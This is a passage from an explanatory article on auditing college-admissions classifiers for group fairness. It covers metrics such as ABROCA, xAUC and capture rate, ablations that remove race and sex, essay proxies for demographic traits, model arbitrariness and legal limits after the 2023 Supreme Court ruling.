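where *f* is the false positive rate. For groups A and B the AUCs differ by 0.028, but the curves cross and the ABROCA is 0.054. For the two groups of 100 the AUCs are equal and the ABROCA is 0.32.

ABROCA uses absolute values, so it does not show which group does better. It also compares groups at equal false positive rates, whereas an admissions office applies one cutoff to everybody, which in the example gives false positive rates of 20% and 9%. A poor model can also have a low ABROCA. Gardner and colleagues compared five models that predict who will drop out of online courses, and the one with the lowest average ABROCA between men and women (0.018) had an AUC of only 0.56, little better than guessing. They note that an auditor can restrict the calculation to part of the curve, which makes sense when the size of the Top pool is fixed.

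Chance also inflates ABROCA. Borchers and Baker (2024), in *ABROCA Distributions For Algorithmic Bias Assessment*, simulated two groups for which a model worked equally well and still got a median ABROCA of 0.08 with 100 test cases and 0.03 with 1,000. The inflation is worse with small groups and rare outcomes, and selective admissions has both. *Accuracy Is Not Enough* (2026), an audit of models that track what students have learned, shuffles the group labels 200 times to see how large a value chance alone would produce.

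ABROCA and AUC both compare people only with members of their own group, but applicants compete with everyone. Kallus and Zhou (2019), in *The Fairness of Risk Scores Beyond Classification*, proposed the xAUC, which pairs a positive case from one group with a negative case from the other. For a model they trained on the COMPAS data, the AUC was 0.74 among Black defendants and 0.70 among white ones. But when a Black defendant who did not reoffend was paired with a white defendant who did, the model ranked the Black defendant as safer only 60% of the time. With the races reversed, it ranked the white defendant as safer 81% of the time. In the invented example, an admitted applicant from group A outranks a rejected one from group B 94% of the time, while an admitted applicant from group B outranks a rejected one from group A 80% of the time. The xAUC suits a tool that ranks everybody in one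 list, though it also changes with base rates, as it does here.

### Sorting tools and deciding tools

Anderson, Boodhwani and Baker, in *Assessing the Fairness of Graduation Predictions*, chose their measures by asking who each error would hurt. Their models predicted whether students would graduate, so that advisers could help those at risk. Wrongly flagging a student led to an unneeded meeting, but missing one could leave a struggling student without help, so the researchers worried more about the second error. In admissions, the same reasoning gives different answers for a tool that sets the order in which applications are read and one that decides who is admitted.

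Capture rate is the best measure for comparing groups in a sorting tool, because the applicants who lose out are those the college would want but reads late. A false positive takes up some of a reader's time. Wu and colleagues suggest minimising a weighted total of the two kinds of error while keeping the groups' false negative rates within a small tolerance of each other. For a sorting tool, that would mean weighting false negatives heavily and keeping capture rates nearly equal across groups.

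The other measures have narrower uses in sorting. Selection rates show who gets the early readings. They do not use past admission decisions, so they are the better choice for a college that distrusts its own. Precision matters because officers may start to discount a group's applicants in the Top pool if those applicants rarely get in. Calibration is important if officers see the expected admission rate of each pool, as Lee and colleagues propose, and matters much less if the score only sets the order. AUC and ABROCA are useful before the office has settled on a cutoff, or when it has only rankings. Nielsen and colleagues used ABROCA because human assessors at Danish universities rank applicants without giving them probabilities.

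When admission depends on the tool's output alone, a false negative is a rejection, and a false positive takes another applicant's place. Precision and the false positive rate then matter much more, and a group's selection rate is its admission rate. Calibration also matters more, because no reader corrects the score.

Capture rate, false positive rate, precision, AUC and calibration all require decisions that people made independently of the model. Once the model makes the decisions, a college can calculate these measures only on old applications or on a sample that people continue to read in full. A college that moves from using a model to sort applications to letting it decide them should set up such a sample first.

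Kizilcec and Lee think equal selection rates fit best when groups start from an even position or when the tool's action harms people, while measures based on outcomes fit better when the aim is to find qualified people. They expect an admissions system to need some of both, since colleges want the most qualified applicants and a diverse class, but no formula gives the right weights for the two kinds of measure.

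### Changing one attribute

A behavioural test compares an application with an altered copy of itself, while the other measures compare different people. The auditor changes one attribute, such as legacy status from yes to no, runs the model again and records how much the score changes. Repeating this for many applications gives the average effect of the attribute and shows which applicants it affects most.

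Suppose a model places 60% of legacy applicants and 30% of others in the Top pool. The auditor switches legacy status off in every legacy application, keeps the same cutoff, and finds that 45% still reach the pool. Half of the 30-point gap comes directly from the legacy field. The rest comes from grades, activities and other differences between the groups. The auditor cannot tell from this test whether this second half reflects stronger applications or the advantages of having parents who went to college.

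The two methods can also disagree in the other direction. If women have better grades on average and the model lowers their scores for being women, their selection rate may equal men's, and only the behavioural test would reveal the penalty. Ferrara (2026), in *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness*, describes how a model can favour a group on one feature and penalise it on another so that the effects cancel. He proposes calculating how much each feature contributed to each person's score, then training a second model to predict the person's group from those contributions alone. If its predictions are better than chance, the original model treats the groups differently, even if their selection rates are identical.

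Behavioural tests do not need admission decisions, so they work for a tool that makes those decisions itself. They can also produce a result for a group with only a few dozen members. But the auditor must be able to run the model, and a college that buys a commercial product may not be able to.

The main weakness of tests that change one field in an application is that related information usually stays the same. If the model has no field for sex, the test necessarily finds no effect, although the model may still infer sex from an applicant's activities. Changing one field can also produce a contradictory record. Lee and colleagues' data, for example, had separate fields for sex and gender identity, and for ethnicity and underrepresented-minority status, so changing only one of a pair makes them conflict. The training data contained few or no such records, so the resulting score may mean little.

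Counterfactual fairness, a more demanding version of the idea, requires that a person's score would have been the same had they belonged to another group, including any effects on their schooling, activities and essays. Kizilcec and Lee explain that an auditor needs a valid causal model to work this out, mostly from data in which group membership was not randomly assigned, and that for some applicants the data may contain no similar person from the other group.

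## An audit of female, minority and legacy applicants at one university

Lee and colleagues (2023) reported only a few of these measures: the capture rate for all applicants together, each group's share of the Top pool, and calibration for women and URM applicants. Readers can also use the published group sizes and percentages to calculate selection rates for all three groups and bounds on several other measures.

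### The model against the SAT

The researchers trained their classifier on four-fifths of the 13,248 applications, using the software's default settings. They withheld SAT, ACT and English proficiency scores but kept results from Advanced Placement, International Baccalaureate and SAT subject tests. The capture rate did not change when they also removed the subject tests.

The other 2,650 applications were the test data, and the university had admitted 309 of these applicants. The study compared the model with the university's own sort, which combined SAT or ACT scores with "a few demographic markers" that the study does not list. Each method put 1,509 applicants in its Top pool. The model's pool contained 284 of the 309 admitted applicants (91.9%), and the SAT-based pool contained 255 (82.5%). Random selection would have captured about 57%. The model left 25 admitted applicants outside its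 Top pool, compared with 54 for the SAT-based sort, and put 14 admitted applicants in the Bottom pool, compared with 30.

The university admitted 18.8% of the applicants in the model's Top pool and 16.9% of those in the SAT-based pool, and the highest possible figure was 20.5%. The difference is clearer among the 1,141 applicants that each sort placed below the cutoff. The university admitted 2.2% of them under the model's sort and 4.7% under the SAT-based sort.

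When Lee and colleagues added SAT, ACT and English scores to the model, the capture rate rose only to 92.6%, or two more admitted applicants. The URM share of the Top pool fell from 22.9% to 20.3%, or about 40 fewer people. The rest of the application apparently already contained most of the information in the scores that could help predict these decisions.

The comparison may be slightly unfair to the model. Officers read the SAT-based Top pool first, and places can run out before they reach equally good applicants further down. *Algorithms for College Admissions Decision Support* (Lee, Harvey and colleagues, 2024) describes officers filling the class this way. If that happened in 2019–20, the SAT sort influenced the decisions used to score it.

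Other features of the test probably inflate the model's measured accuracy. The test data combine the early and regular rounds, and the university admitted early applicants at three times the rate of regular ones. The model's inputs included each applicant's round, so some of its accuracy may come from ranking early applicants high, which doesn't help an officer reading only regular applications in January.

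Another problem is that whether a university admits one person depends on who else applied. *Capacity Constraints Make Admissions Processes Less Predictable* (Dong, Garg and Dean, 2026) shows that a model that scores applicants one at a time and takes the highest scorers can reproduce the choices of a college that ranks everyone on a single scale, where any stronger newcomer displaces the lowest-ranked admit. Such a model cannot reproduce the choices of a college that fills half its places by English results and half by maths results, because a strong English student and a strong maths student displace different people. In data from New York City's high school admissions, predictions got worse as the applicant pool became less like the one in the training data, and they got worse faster for schools with more complicated rules.

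Lee and colleagues acknowledge that they treated decisions as independent. Their test could not measure the effect of this assumption, since the training and test applicants had competed for the same places in the same year. Lee, Alvero and colleagues (2026) provide some evidence on later years in *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?* They built two similar models at what they describe as the same institution. The models' AUCs were 0.87 and 0.88 on regular applicants from 2020–21, and 0.81 and 0.82 on early applicants from 2021–22. The models still ranked the later applicants well, though the change of year, the change of round or both could have caused the drop.

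### Shares of the Top pool

For the subgroup audit, Lee and colleagues compared the make-up of the two Top pools with that of the admitted class.

| | URM | Female | Legacy |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 2,650 test applicants | 14.6% | 29.2% | 3.0% |
| SAT-based Top pool | 8.7% | 28.6% | 3.6% |
| Model's Top pool | 22.9% | 40.0% | 5.0% |
| The 309 admitted applicants | 26.9% | 45.3% | 9.1% |

The model's pool is closer to the admitted class for all three groups. The gap fell from 18 percentage points to 4 for underrepresented-minority applicants and from 17 to 5 for women, but only from 5.5 to 4.1 for legacy applicants.

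The study also gives higher shares for the whole admitted class of 2019–20, at 51.4% women and 30.0% URM. The table's 45.3% and 26.9% are the right figures to compare with the Top pools, because the pools contain only test applicants. Lee and colleagues do not explain why the table and whole-class figures differ. In a random fifth of the class, a six-point gap in the share of women would arise by chance only about once in 60 draws, so the two sets of figures may not count quite the same people. Compared with the whole class, the model's pool would have a share of women 11 points lower and a share of URM applicants 7 points lower.

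### Selection rates

The published shares and totals are enough to calculate each group's selection rate:

selection rate = (group's share of Top pool × 1,509) / (group's share of applicants × 2,650)

URM applicants made up 22.9% of the 1,509 applicants in the model's Top pool, or about 346 people, and 14.6% of all 2,650 applicants, or about 387. The model therefore put 89% of URM applicants in the Top pool. The other figures below are calculated the same way.

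| | Applicants | Admitted | In SAT-based Top pool | In model's Top pool |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| URM | 387 | 83 (21%) | 131 (34%) | 346 (89%) |
| Female | 774 | 140 (18%) | 432 (56%) | 604 (78%) |
| Legacy | 80 | 28 (35%) | 54 (68%) | 75 or 76 (95%) |
| Everyone | 2,650 | 309 (12%) | 1,509 (57%) | 1,509 (57%) |

The published percentages are rounded, so a count calculated from them could be off by one. This matters only for legacy applicants, whose selection rate under the model could be anywhere from 94% to 96%.

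The change for URM applicants is much larger than it appears from the shares. The SAT sort placed 34% of them in the Top pool, compared with 61% of everyone else. The model placed 89% of them there, compared with 51% of everyone else, so they went from 27 points behind to 38 points ahead. The SAT sort placed 56% of women and 57% of other applicants in the Top pool, while the model placed 78% of women and 48% of other applicants there.

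All three groups had higher admission rates than other applicants, and the cutoff is lenient, since the university admitted only about one in 45 of the applicants below it. Any reasonable ranking would place most of a group with a 35% admission rate above that cutoff, so a high selection rate doesn't prove that the model gives a group a larger boost than the university did.

The usual worry about legacy applicants, however, is over-promotion. At most five fell below the cutoff. The university rejected about 52, so the model must have put at least 47 of those in the Top pool. That is a false positive rate of 90% or more, compared with 52% for all rejected applicants. Almost every legacy applicant would have had an early reading, whether or not the university went on to admit them.

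The model's high selection rate for legacies displaces few other applicants because there are so few legacies. At the overall rate of 57%, it would have put about 46 of them in the pool instead of 75 or 76, freeing about 30 of the 1,509 places. With a smaller pool or a larger legacy group, the same tendency could displace many more people.

The later models by Lee, Alvero and colleagues also ranked women and URM applicants high. The researchers scored 19,545 regular applications from 2021–22 by decile, with 10 the highest. URM applicants averaged 7.4 under one model and 7.9 under the other, while everyone else averaged 5.2 and 5.1. Women averaged 6.7 under both models and men 4.9. The models used the same features and method, but one was trained on 2020–21 alone and the other on 2019–20 as well. The URM average differed by half a decile between them, while the average for women hardly changed,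 so some group results depend on which past decisions a model is trained on. The researchers included legacy status among the features but reported no average for legacy applicants.

### Why closeness to the admitted class is a weak test

The Top pool was almost five times the size of the admitted class, so it could not match the class's share of a group with few applicants. If the model had put all 80 legacy applicants in the pool, they would have been 5.3% of it. Matching the admitted class's 9.1% would have required 137 legacy applicants. The model's 5.0% was therefore nearly the highest share possible, and the four-point gap could not have closed. The pool also could not have matched the 26.9% URM share of admits, because URM applicants could have made up at most 25.6% of it.

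With these ceilings, being "closer to the admitted class" means little more than having more of the group in the pool. For legacy applicants, a model would get the best result by selecting every one of them.

The ceiling for women is 51.3%, so in their case the model's share could have exceeded the 45.3% in the admitted class. But comparing the two shares is still a poor way to judge whether the model picked the women the university admitted. The university rejected about 634 women in the test data. A pool of those women and 875 rejected men would contain no admitted applicants, yet it would be 42% female, which is closer to the admitted class than the model's 40%.

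A pool can also fail the comparison with the admitted class even if it includes every admitted applicant. Suppose a sort captured all 309 admitted applicants and filled the other 1,200 places by lottery from the rejected applicants. On average, that pool would be 15.8% URM, 30.8% female and 3.6% legacy. It would look much less like the admitted class than the model's pool does, even though the model's pool left out 25 admitted applicants. The make-up of a large pool depends mainly on which rejected applicants are in it.

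Lee, Harvey and colleagues trained a similar model on three years of regular applications and tested it on the 15,540 from 2022–23, with a Top pool of only 20%. The smaller pool makes the comparison more demanding, because the URM share of its 3,108 places could have been anything up to about 81%. URM applicants were 16% of applicants, 53% of the Top pool and 51% of admits, a close match that was far from guaranteed. The model put about 65% of URM applicants in the Top pool, compared with 11% of other applicants. The researchers also varied the size of the pool, and the differences between the models they compared shrank as it grew.

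The URM share of admits in that study was nearly double the 2019–20 figure. But that study covers only the regular round, and it counts Black, Latino, Native American, Native Hawaiian and other Pacific Islander applicants as URM, while the 2023 study does not define the term. The two sets of percentages therefore do not establish a trend.

### Calibration by tenths

Lee and colleagues also checked calibration by comparing predicted and actual admission rates in each of the ten pools of 265 test applicants. Across the pools, the correlation between the two rates was 0.998 for all applicants, 0.996 for women and 0.985 for URM applicants.

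The correlations are weaker evidence than they look, because correlation does not measure calibration. If a model predicted admission rates of 10%, 20% and 40% in three pools and the actual rates were 5%, 10% and 20%, the correlation would be 1, even though every prediction was twice the actual rate. The charts are better evidence because they show the rates themselves, with 95% confidence intervals. In them, the predicted rate stays close to the actual one. Lee and colleagues describe the pools as "reasonably" calibrated, which seems fair for applicants as a whole.

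There is little evidence about URM applicants at the bottom of the ranking. Only about 41 URM applicants fell outside the Top pool, so the lowest four pools hold at most ten each on average. If the university admitted none of the ten in a pool, the 95% interval for the true admission rate would still run from 0 to 31%. A model could therefore badly underestimate these applicants without the error being visible in the chart.

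Although the model was well calibrated in the pools, its predictions for individuals were still very uncertain. Its estimates for rejected applicants cluster near 0, while those for admitted applicants are spread from 0 to 1. The model could identify many applicants who had little chance, but it was much less able to identify those who would get in. Lee and colleagues suggest that the final decisions depended largely on the materials missing from their data.

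### Results missing from the study

The most important omission is the capture rate by group. The model missed 25 admitted applicants, and the study does not report which groups they belonged to. If all 25 were URM, the model captured 58 of the 83 admitted URM applicants (70%) and every other admitted applicant. If none were, it captured all 83 and 89% of the others. The published figures are therefore compatible with anything from a 30-point disadvantage for URM applicants to an 11-point advantage. The capture rate was at least 82% for women, and also for legacy applicants because so few legacy applicants fell below the cutoff.

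The middle of the URM range is more likely than either end, given that the model selected nine in ten URM applicants. But the selection rate alone doesn't establish this, since the one in ten left out could include many of those the university wanted. A table of a few lines, giving captured and missed applicants by group, would have shown where in the range the figure falls.

The study has no calibration results for legacy applicants. Eighty people are too few to divide into ten pools, but Lee and colleagues could have compared the average prediction for the whole group with its actual admission rate of 35%. An average well above 35% would have meant that the model exaggerated the university's preference. Without that comparison, the 95% selection rate could have come from a model that copied the preference accurately or from one that exaggerated it.

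There are also no results for separate racial groups, so the 89% selection rate could hide differences within the URM category. Lee, Harvey and colleagues later charted the Top pool by applicants' self-reported race and ethnicity, so the data allow a finer breakdown.

The three groups also leave out a large part of the applicant pool. International applicants made up 27% of the 2021–22 applications that Lee, Alvero and colleagues scored. They averaged about 3 out of 10, compared with 6.4 for domestic applicants, a much wider gap than the one between men and women. Their scores may be low because the university admitted few international applicants in the years the models learned from. The 2023 audit gives no figures for this group, so readers cannot tell whether its model also ranked them low or missed the ones the university admitted.

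## Removing race, sex and family background from the model

A college can no longer safely sort applicants with a model that takes race as an input, so it needs to know how the model would behave without it. Researchers study this with an ablation, in which they delete some columns from the data, train a new model on the remaining columns of the same applications, and compare the two models on the same test data. A behavioural test instead keeps the old model and edits one field in each application. After an ablation, the new model can use other columns to make up for the missing ones, so the comparison shows what the deleted information added to the rest of the file. If little changes, the attribute may never have mattered, or other columns may have provided the same information.

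### Removing every sensitive attribute together

In 2023, Lee and colleagues deleted race and ethnicity, underrepresented-minority (URM) status, sex, gender identity, religious preference, age, citizenship, geographical region, family income, parents' education and first-generation status from the model. They retrained it and again put the 1,509 highest-ranked test applicants in the Top pool. The share of the 309 admitted applicants who were in the pool fell from 91.9% (284 people) to 87.1% (269). The URM share of the pool fell from 22.9% (about 346 people) to 14.6% (about 220), and the female share fell from 40.0% (about 604) to 31.5% (about 475).

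The researchers call the lower capture rate a statistically significant loss and describe the reduced model's performance as similar to that of the SAT-based sort, which captured 255 admitted applicants. The reduced model was about halfway between the other two, with 15 fewer admitted applicants than the full model (p = 0.025) and 14 more than the SAT sort (p = 0.058). These gaps are nearly equal, but only the first is significant at the usual 0.05 threshold. The reduced model also placed many more URM applicants in the Top pool than the SAT sort, which placed 131.

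With race, sex and family background removed, the model placed 57% of both URM and other applicants in the Top pool, which satisfies statistical parity. The full model had favoured URM applicants by 38 points. But the university had admitted 21% of its URM applicants and 10% of the others, so URM applicants made up 26.9% of the admitted class and only 14.6% of the reduced model's Top pool. Lee and colleagues measured fairness by closeness to the admitted class, and by that standard the reduced model was less fair. They concluded that sensitive attributes improve both accuracy and equity.

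An invented example shows where the disagreement comes from. A college had 400 applicants whose data were identical except for race, and it admitted 40 of the 100 URM applicants and 30 of the 300 others. A model with race as an input gives the URM applicants a probability of 0.40 and the others 0.10. A model without it gives all 400 the same probability, 70/400, or 0.175. If the Top pool has room for 100 applicants, the model with race fills it with the 100 URM applicants and captures 40 admitted people. The model without race can only fill it at random, so on average it selects 25% of each group, or 25 URM applicants and 75 others, and captures 17.5 admitted people. It is also badly calibrated within each group, because its scores are too low for URM applicants and too high for the others.

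Whether that is a fault in the model depends on why the college admitted URM applicants four times as often as others with the same data. An ablation cannot show whether admissions officers gave weight to race itself or saw something in the essays and recommendation letters that is missing from the data.

Lee and colleagues removed race, sex, income, parents' education and region together, so their design can't show which removal caused which change. Removing sex probably accounts for most of the fall in the female share, but removing region or income could account for part of the fall in the URM share. Removing the attributes one at a time, and then in combinations, would have separated their effects better. Removing all five also doesn't match any rule that colleges face, since they may still use income, parents' education and region.

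Legacy status was not among the deleted attributes, so the reduced model could still use the fact that an applicant's relative had attended this university. It no longer had data on whether the applicant's parents had attended any college. Legacy applicants made up 5.0% of the Top pool before and after the deletion, which shows only that the model ranked them just as high without the other attributes. It does not show whether the model favors legacy applicants. An easy extra test would have been to delete the legacy column and count how many of the 75 or 76 legacy applicants stayed in the pool.

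### Removing race alone

A later study, *Ending Affirmative Action Harms Diversity Without Improving Academic Merit* (Lee, Harvey and colleagues, October 2024), isolates race by simulating policy changes with the model whose 20% Top pool was 53% URM. The study used 59,833 applications, and the 15,540 in the test data came from the last cycle before the Supreme Court's ruling.

They compared this model, which used every available feature, with three reduced versions. The first left out 12 features that record race, ethnicity or URM status. The second left out only the intended major, for comparison. Major also divides applicants into groups with different chances of admission, but it does not mark a historically disadvantaged group. The third left out 29 features that applicants cannot control, including race, sex, socioeconomic status, citizenship, family education and type of school. The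 researchers counted applicants as low-income if they had received a fee waiver.

| | URM | Low-income | First-generation | Admitted or waitlisted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All test applicants | 16% | 32% | 20% | 21% |
| Top pool, all features | 53% | 31% | 27% | 47% |
| Top pool, no race | 20% | 26% | 26% | 49% |
| Top pool, no major | 52% | 32% | 29% | 46% |
| Top pool, no uncontrollable features | 15% | 16% | 11% | 46% |

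Removing race cut the number of URM applicants in the Top pool by 62%, from about 1,650 to 620, while removing the major hardly changed it. The selection rate for URM applicants fell from 65% to about 25%, and the rate for everyone else rose from 11% to 19%. URM applicants were still selected at a higher rate than others, probably in part because the remaining features carry some of the same information as race. Removing the other features that applicants can't control as well lowered the URM share of the pool to slightly below the URM share of applicants.

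Lee, Harvey and colleagues found no matching gain in either of their two measures of academic merit. The average test percentile of those in the Top pool who had submitted scores rose from 97.0 to 97.8, roughly the difference between 1480 and 1490 on the SAT. The average for admitted applicants was 98.3. The share of the pool that the university had admitted or put on its waiting list rose from 47% to 49%. With a crude ranking by most advanced maths course, then by test score, that share was only 37%.

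The test result supports the study's conclusion, although about a third of recent applicants submitted no score. The other measure is harder to interpret because about three-quarters of the people it counts were on the waiting list, and they differed greatly from the admitted class. URM applicants were 51% of the roughly 777 people admitted but only 21% of the 3,279 admitted or waitlisted, which implies that they were about 12% of the waiting list. A model without race may rank more of the eventual waiting list highly and fewer of the eventual admits, and this measure would not show the loss. The study gives no capture rate for admitted applicants alone, which is the figure that fell in 2023. The study is evidence that removing race leaves the pool about as strong academically, but it does not show that readers would find the eventual admits just as early.

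The URM share also fell when the researchers changed the size of the Top pool, and when they trained the models to predict admission or a place on the waiting list. Simulations of this kind assume that the admissions office deletes some columns and changes nothing else, but colleges and applicants have both had time to adapt. Lee, Harvey and colleagues noted that early reports after the ruling showed large falls in URM enrolment at some selective colleges but not at others.

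### Places in the Top pool that depend on chance

The same study tested how much an applicant's placement depends on which past applications happened to be in the training data. Lee, Harvey and colleagues drew 1,000 random samples from their training data by bootstrapping, which means putting each application back after drawing it, so that some appeared more than once in a sample and others not at all. They trained the same kind of model on each sample and counted, for every test applicant, how many of the 1,000 models put that person in the Top pool.

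From these counts they calculated each applicant's self-consistency, the probability that two of the models, chosen at random, agree about the applicant:

sc = 1 − 2*M*₀*M*₁ / (*M*(*M* − 1))

Here *M* is the number of models, *M*₁ the number that put the applicant in the Top pool and *M*₀ the number that did not. Self-consistency is 1 if all the models give an applicant the same result and about 0.5 if they split evenly. The researchers treated an outcome as consistent if its self-consistency was at least 0.95, which requires the same result from at least 975 of the 1,000 models.

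With all features included, 60% of applicants were consistently outside the Top pool, 9% were consistently in it, and the results for the other 31% varied with the sample. The pool holds 20% of applicants, or 3,108 places. About 1,400 of these places went to the same people almost every time, and some 4,800 applicants competed for most of the other 1,700. Without race, only 5% of applicants were consistently in the pool and 42% had varying results, so about three-quarters of the places depended partly on chance.

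This happens because many applicants near the cutoff have almost the same estimated probability. A slightly different set of past applications produces slightly different trees, which rank these applicants in a different order. Race was a strong predictor of this university's decisions, and removing it probably left more applicants with similar estimates. The figures may overstate the problem for an office that retrains its model on nearly the same records, because each bootstrap sample leaves out about 37% of the original applications.

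In the preprint by Lee, Harvey and colleagues, removing race made outcomes more arbitrary for Hispanic, multiracial, Asian and white applicants and for those who gave no race. Outcomes became slightly less arbitrary for Black applicants, but only because more of them were consistently left out of the Top pool. Averaged over all applicants, disagreement between models was 39% higher without race. Disagreement in a mix of models with and without race was 66% higher than among models that all used race, so removing race also changed who was in the pool.

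A subgroup audit can easily miss all this, because two models may select women at the same rate, and so get the same audit result, while putting different women in the Top pool. An office can reduce the problem by averaging the scores of many models, as Lee, Harvey and colleagues suggest, though the average still gives little reason to prefer one near-tied applicant to another. It could also treat everyone close to the cutoff as tied and read those files in random order. The problem matters less where officers see a score from 1 to 10 beside each file and no cutoff decides who is read, as in the field experiment by Lee, Alvero and colleagues.

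### Proxies

A proxy is a feature that reveals an attribute the model has not been given. Fagan (2025), in *Proxy Discrimination After Students for Fair Admissions*, gives the example of an imaginary bank whose model predicts loan defaults from whether applicants have changed their last name and how many joint accounts they have. When a statistician adds marital status to the model, both features lose all their predictive power, because they were useful only as signs of divorce. An auditor can check an admissions classifier the same way, by putting the deleted attribute back and looking for features whose influence shrinks.

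Application essays contain many such clues. *AI and Holistic Review* (Alvero, Arthurs and colleagues, 2020) analysed 283,676 essays that 93,136 applicants had sent to a selective public university system over two admission cycles. All the applicants identified as Latinx, so differences in writing between ethnic groups cannot explain the results. The researchers trained three kinds of model to predict from an essay's words whether its author was male or female and whether the family's reported income was above or below the median of about $43,000.

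| | Sex | Income above or below median |
|---|---|---|
| Always guessing the commoner answer | 58% | 50% |
| Naive Bayes (compares word frequencies) | 71% | 63% |
| Logistic regression | 77% | 66% |
| Neural network | 77% | 67% |

The simple models did nearly as well as the neural network, which suggests that ordinary word choice carries most of the information. Women used "softball" about 41 times as often as men, and men used "baseball" about 15 times as often as women. Applicants from poorer families were about six times as likely to use "undocumented" or "deported" and wrote more about rent and bills, while those from richer families wrote more about scouting and Switzerland. Income was probably harder to predict because no single word separated rich from poor as sharply as "softball" separated women from men. The income model was wrong about a third of the time, but it used only one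 essay, while an admissions classifier also has the rest of the file.

Alvero and colleagues argued that colleges should assume essays carry strong signals about who wrote them and should not judge merit by computer readings alone. They also argued that colleges could use models that detect these signals to warn human readers about patterns that might bias them. They acknowledged that the same models could help someone pick out a group to favour or exclude.

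The finding also makes the 2023 ablation harder to interpret. Lee and colleagues deleted the sex field but kept 375 columns of text features drawn from applicants' descriptions of their activities and honours, where words like "softball" or "cheerleading" are likely to appear. The reduced model may therefore have recovered some information about sex. It still selected 61% of women and 55% of other applicants, though stronger applications from women could also explain that gap.

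A model may be able to predict an applicant's sex from a word such as "softball", but it gives weight to the word only if doing so helps to predict past decisions. Where a college has favoured women, the word may raise an applicant's score, and a woman who lists chess and robotics would not get that increase. Replacing an attribute with proxies can therefore spread an advantage, or a penalty, unevenly within a group. An audit that reports one average for all women would not show this.

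### Whether a model should use race or sex

People who want a model to use these attributes argue that the same record can mean different things in different circumstances. *Dropping Standardized Testing for Admissions Trades Off Information and Access* (2020) shows mathematically that a school admits the most academically able class if it uses group membership when estimating each applicant's skill, then admits those with the highest estimates whatever their group. Ignoring the group loses information about how to interpret a grade or a score. The argument does not carry over directly to an admissions classifier, because the classifier estimates what officers will decide and contains no measure of skill.

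Supporters of including these attributes can also point to the ablations, in which models without them captured fewer admitted applicants or ranked applicants less consistently. Deleting a column rarely removes its influence, because other variables act as proxies for it. Supporters therefore argue that it is better to include race or sex openly, where an auditor can see how much it counts.

Opponents reply that two applicants with the same achievements should have the same score. They also regard the gain in accuracy as circular, since a model trained on decisions that favoured a group will predict those decisions better if group membership is an input. *Racial Preferences at a Texas Medical School* (Puelz, 2026) analysed more than 11,000 applications to Texas Tech's medical school for 2021 and 2022 and found that the school favoured Black and Hispanic applicants over academically similar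 white and Asian ones. A classifier trained on those files with race as an input would reproduce the preference in its scores. The study compared applicants on grades, test scores and a test of judgment, so differences in interviews or letters could account for some of the gap.

The objection about accuracy is sound, but it applies equally to every other feature in the model, including legacy status. The lower capture rate in the 2023 ablation shows that the deleted attributes, or things closely tied to them, helped predict the officers' decisions. It isn't evidence that using them led to better decisions.

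The evidence suggests that income and family background, which many opponents of racial preferences would use instead, are poor substitutes if the aim is to keep the same racial mix. *Assessing the Potential Impact of a Nationwide Class-Based Affirmative Action System* (2015) simulated law school admissions and found that most minority students at top schools came from comparatively affluent backgrounds, and that a preference based on socioeconomic status would not maintain racial diversity. California's experience also supports this conclusion. *The Academic Consequences of Affirmative Action Bans Combined with Diversity Targets* examines UCLA, which adopted holistic admissions in 2006 under a state ban on racial preferences. The change raised the URM share of admitted students by about three percentage points, but it mainly affected which applicants the university chose within each racial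 group.

The effect of including sex in the model depends on the college. The university in the 2023 study admitted women at a higher rate than men, so the sex field probably helped women. At a college where women are the majority and officers favour men to balance the class, it would lower women's scores. An auditor might therefore reasonably recommend keeping the field at one college and removing it at another.

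### What the law leaves open

The law has settled part of this argument through Title IX's limits on the use of sex at public colleges and the 2023 ruling on race. Some states go further. *Beyond Sensitive Attributes, ML Fairness Should Quantify Structural Injustice via Social Determinants* (2025) notes that California's Proposition 209 has banned the use of race, ethnicity and gender at public universities since 1996.

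The law is unsettled on when a permitted feature becomes an illegal substitute for race. The Supreme Court warned in 2023 that "what cannot be done directly cannot be done indirectly". Fagan explains that a college may use features that happen to correlate with race, such as languages spoken, but may not choose them in order to raise or lower a racial group's numbers. In his example, a college marks down the combination of high test scores and volunteering because it is common among East Asian applicants, which would be unlawful even if nobody looked at race.

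Intent is hard to establish when a program has chosen the weights, so Fagan proposes comparing models. If two predict equally well, the lawful one would be the one whose features reveal less about race. Lawmakers could also cap how much a model's features may reveal about race. The comparison works if the model predicts something neutral, such as university grades, but it works badly for a classifier trained on decisions from before 2023, when officers could consider race, because features that reveal race help it predict those decisions. Lee, Harvey and colleagues worry in their preprint that training on such decisions could itself break the law by carrying affirmative action forward. They suggest also training on waiting-list decisions, where race seems to have mattered less.

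In August 2026 the Justice Department accused Duke University's law school of using personal essays and first-generation status as stand-ins for race, according to the Associated Press' *Justice Department says Duke Law School illegally considered race in admissions* (2026). Duke said it was reviewing the department's letter and was committed to following the law. No court has ruled on the accusation, but a college that deletes race from its model might keep features like these.

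The Supreme Court may soon clarify the rule. In October 2026 it agreed to hear a case about selective middle schools in Montgomery County, Maryland (Balingit, 2026, *Supreme Court to hear case on race in middle school admissions*). Parents say that the district designed a race-neutral policy to admit more Black and Latino pupils and fewer Asian American ones. Lower courts dismissed the case because Asian American pupils were not underrepresented among those admitted relative to their share of applicants, which is in effect a test of selection rates. The justices will consider whether a group must show disproportionate harm to prove that a race-neutral policy was intentional discrimination. If they side with the parents, a college could no longer rely on equal selection rates to defend its model. A challenger might then point to the change in a group's share of the Top pool when the college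 altered the inputs, which an ablation measures.

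## Past admission decisions as the standard of correctness

Lee and colleagues found 284 of 309 admitted applicants in their model's Top pool, counting a placement as correct if the university's officers had made that person an offer. Capture rate, precision, AUC and calibration all compare a model's output with past decisions in this way. An audit that uses them shows how closely a model follows past officers' decisions on women, URM applicants or legacies, but not whether those officers treated the groups fairly. A model that copies an unfair decision scores better on these measures than one that corrects it.

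### St George's Hospital Medical School

St George's Hospital Medical School in London faced this problem more than forty years ago. In the 1970s Geoffrey Franglen, its vice-dean and one of its admissions assessors, began writing a program to do the first sift of applications. According to IEEE Spectrum's *Untold History of AI*, assessors rejected about three-quarters of applicants on the written form alone and about 70% of those they interviewed got an offer, so the first sift decided most cases. Franglen studied how he and his colleagues chose, wrote rules to imitate their choices, and in 1979 had the program and the assessors grade the same applicants. *A Blot on the Profession* (1988), an editorial in the British Medical Journal, puts the correlation between the two at 90–95%. By 1982 the program was doing all the initial selection.

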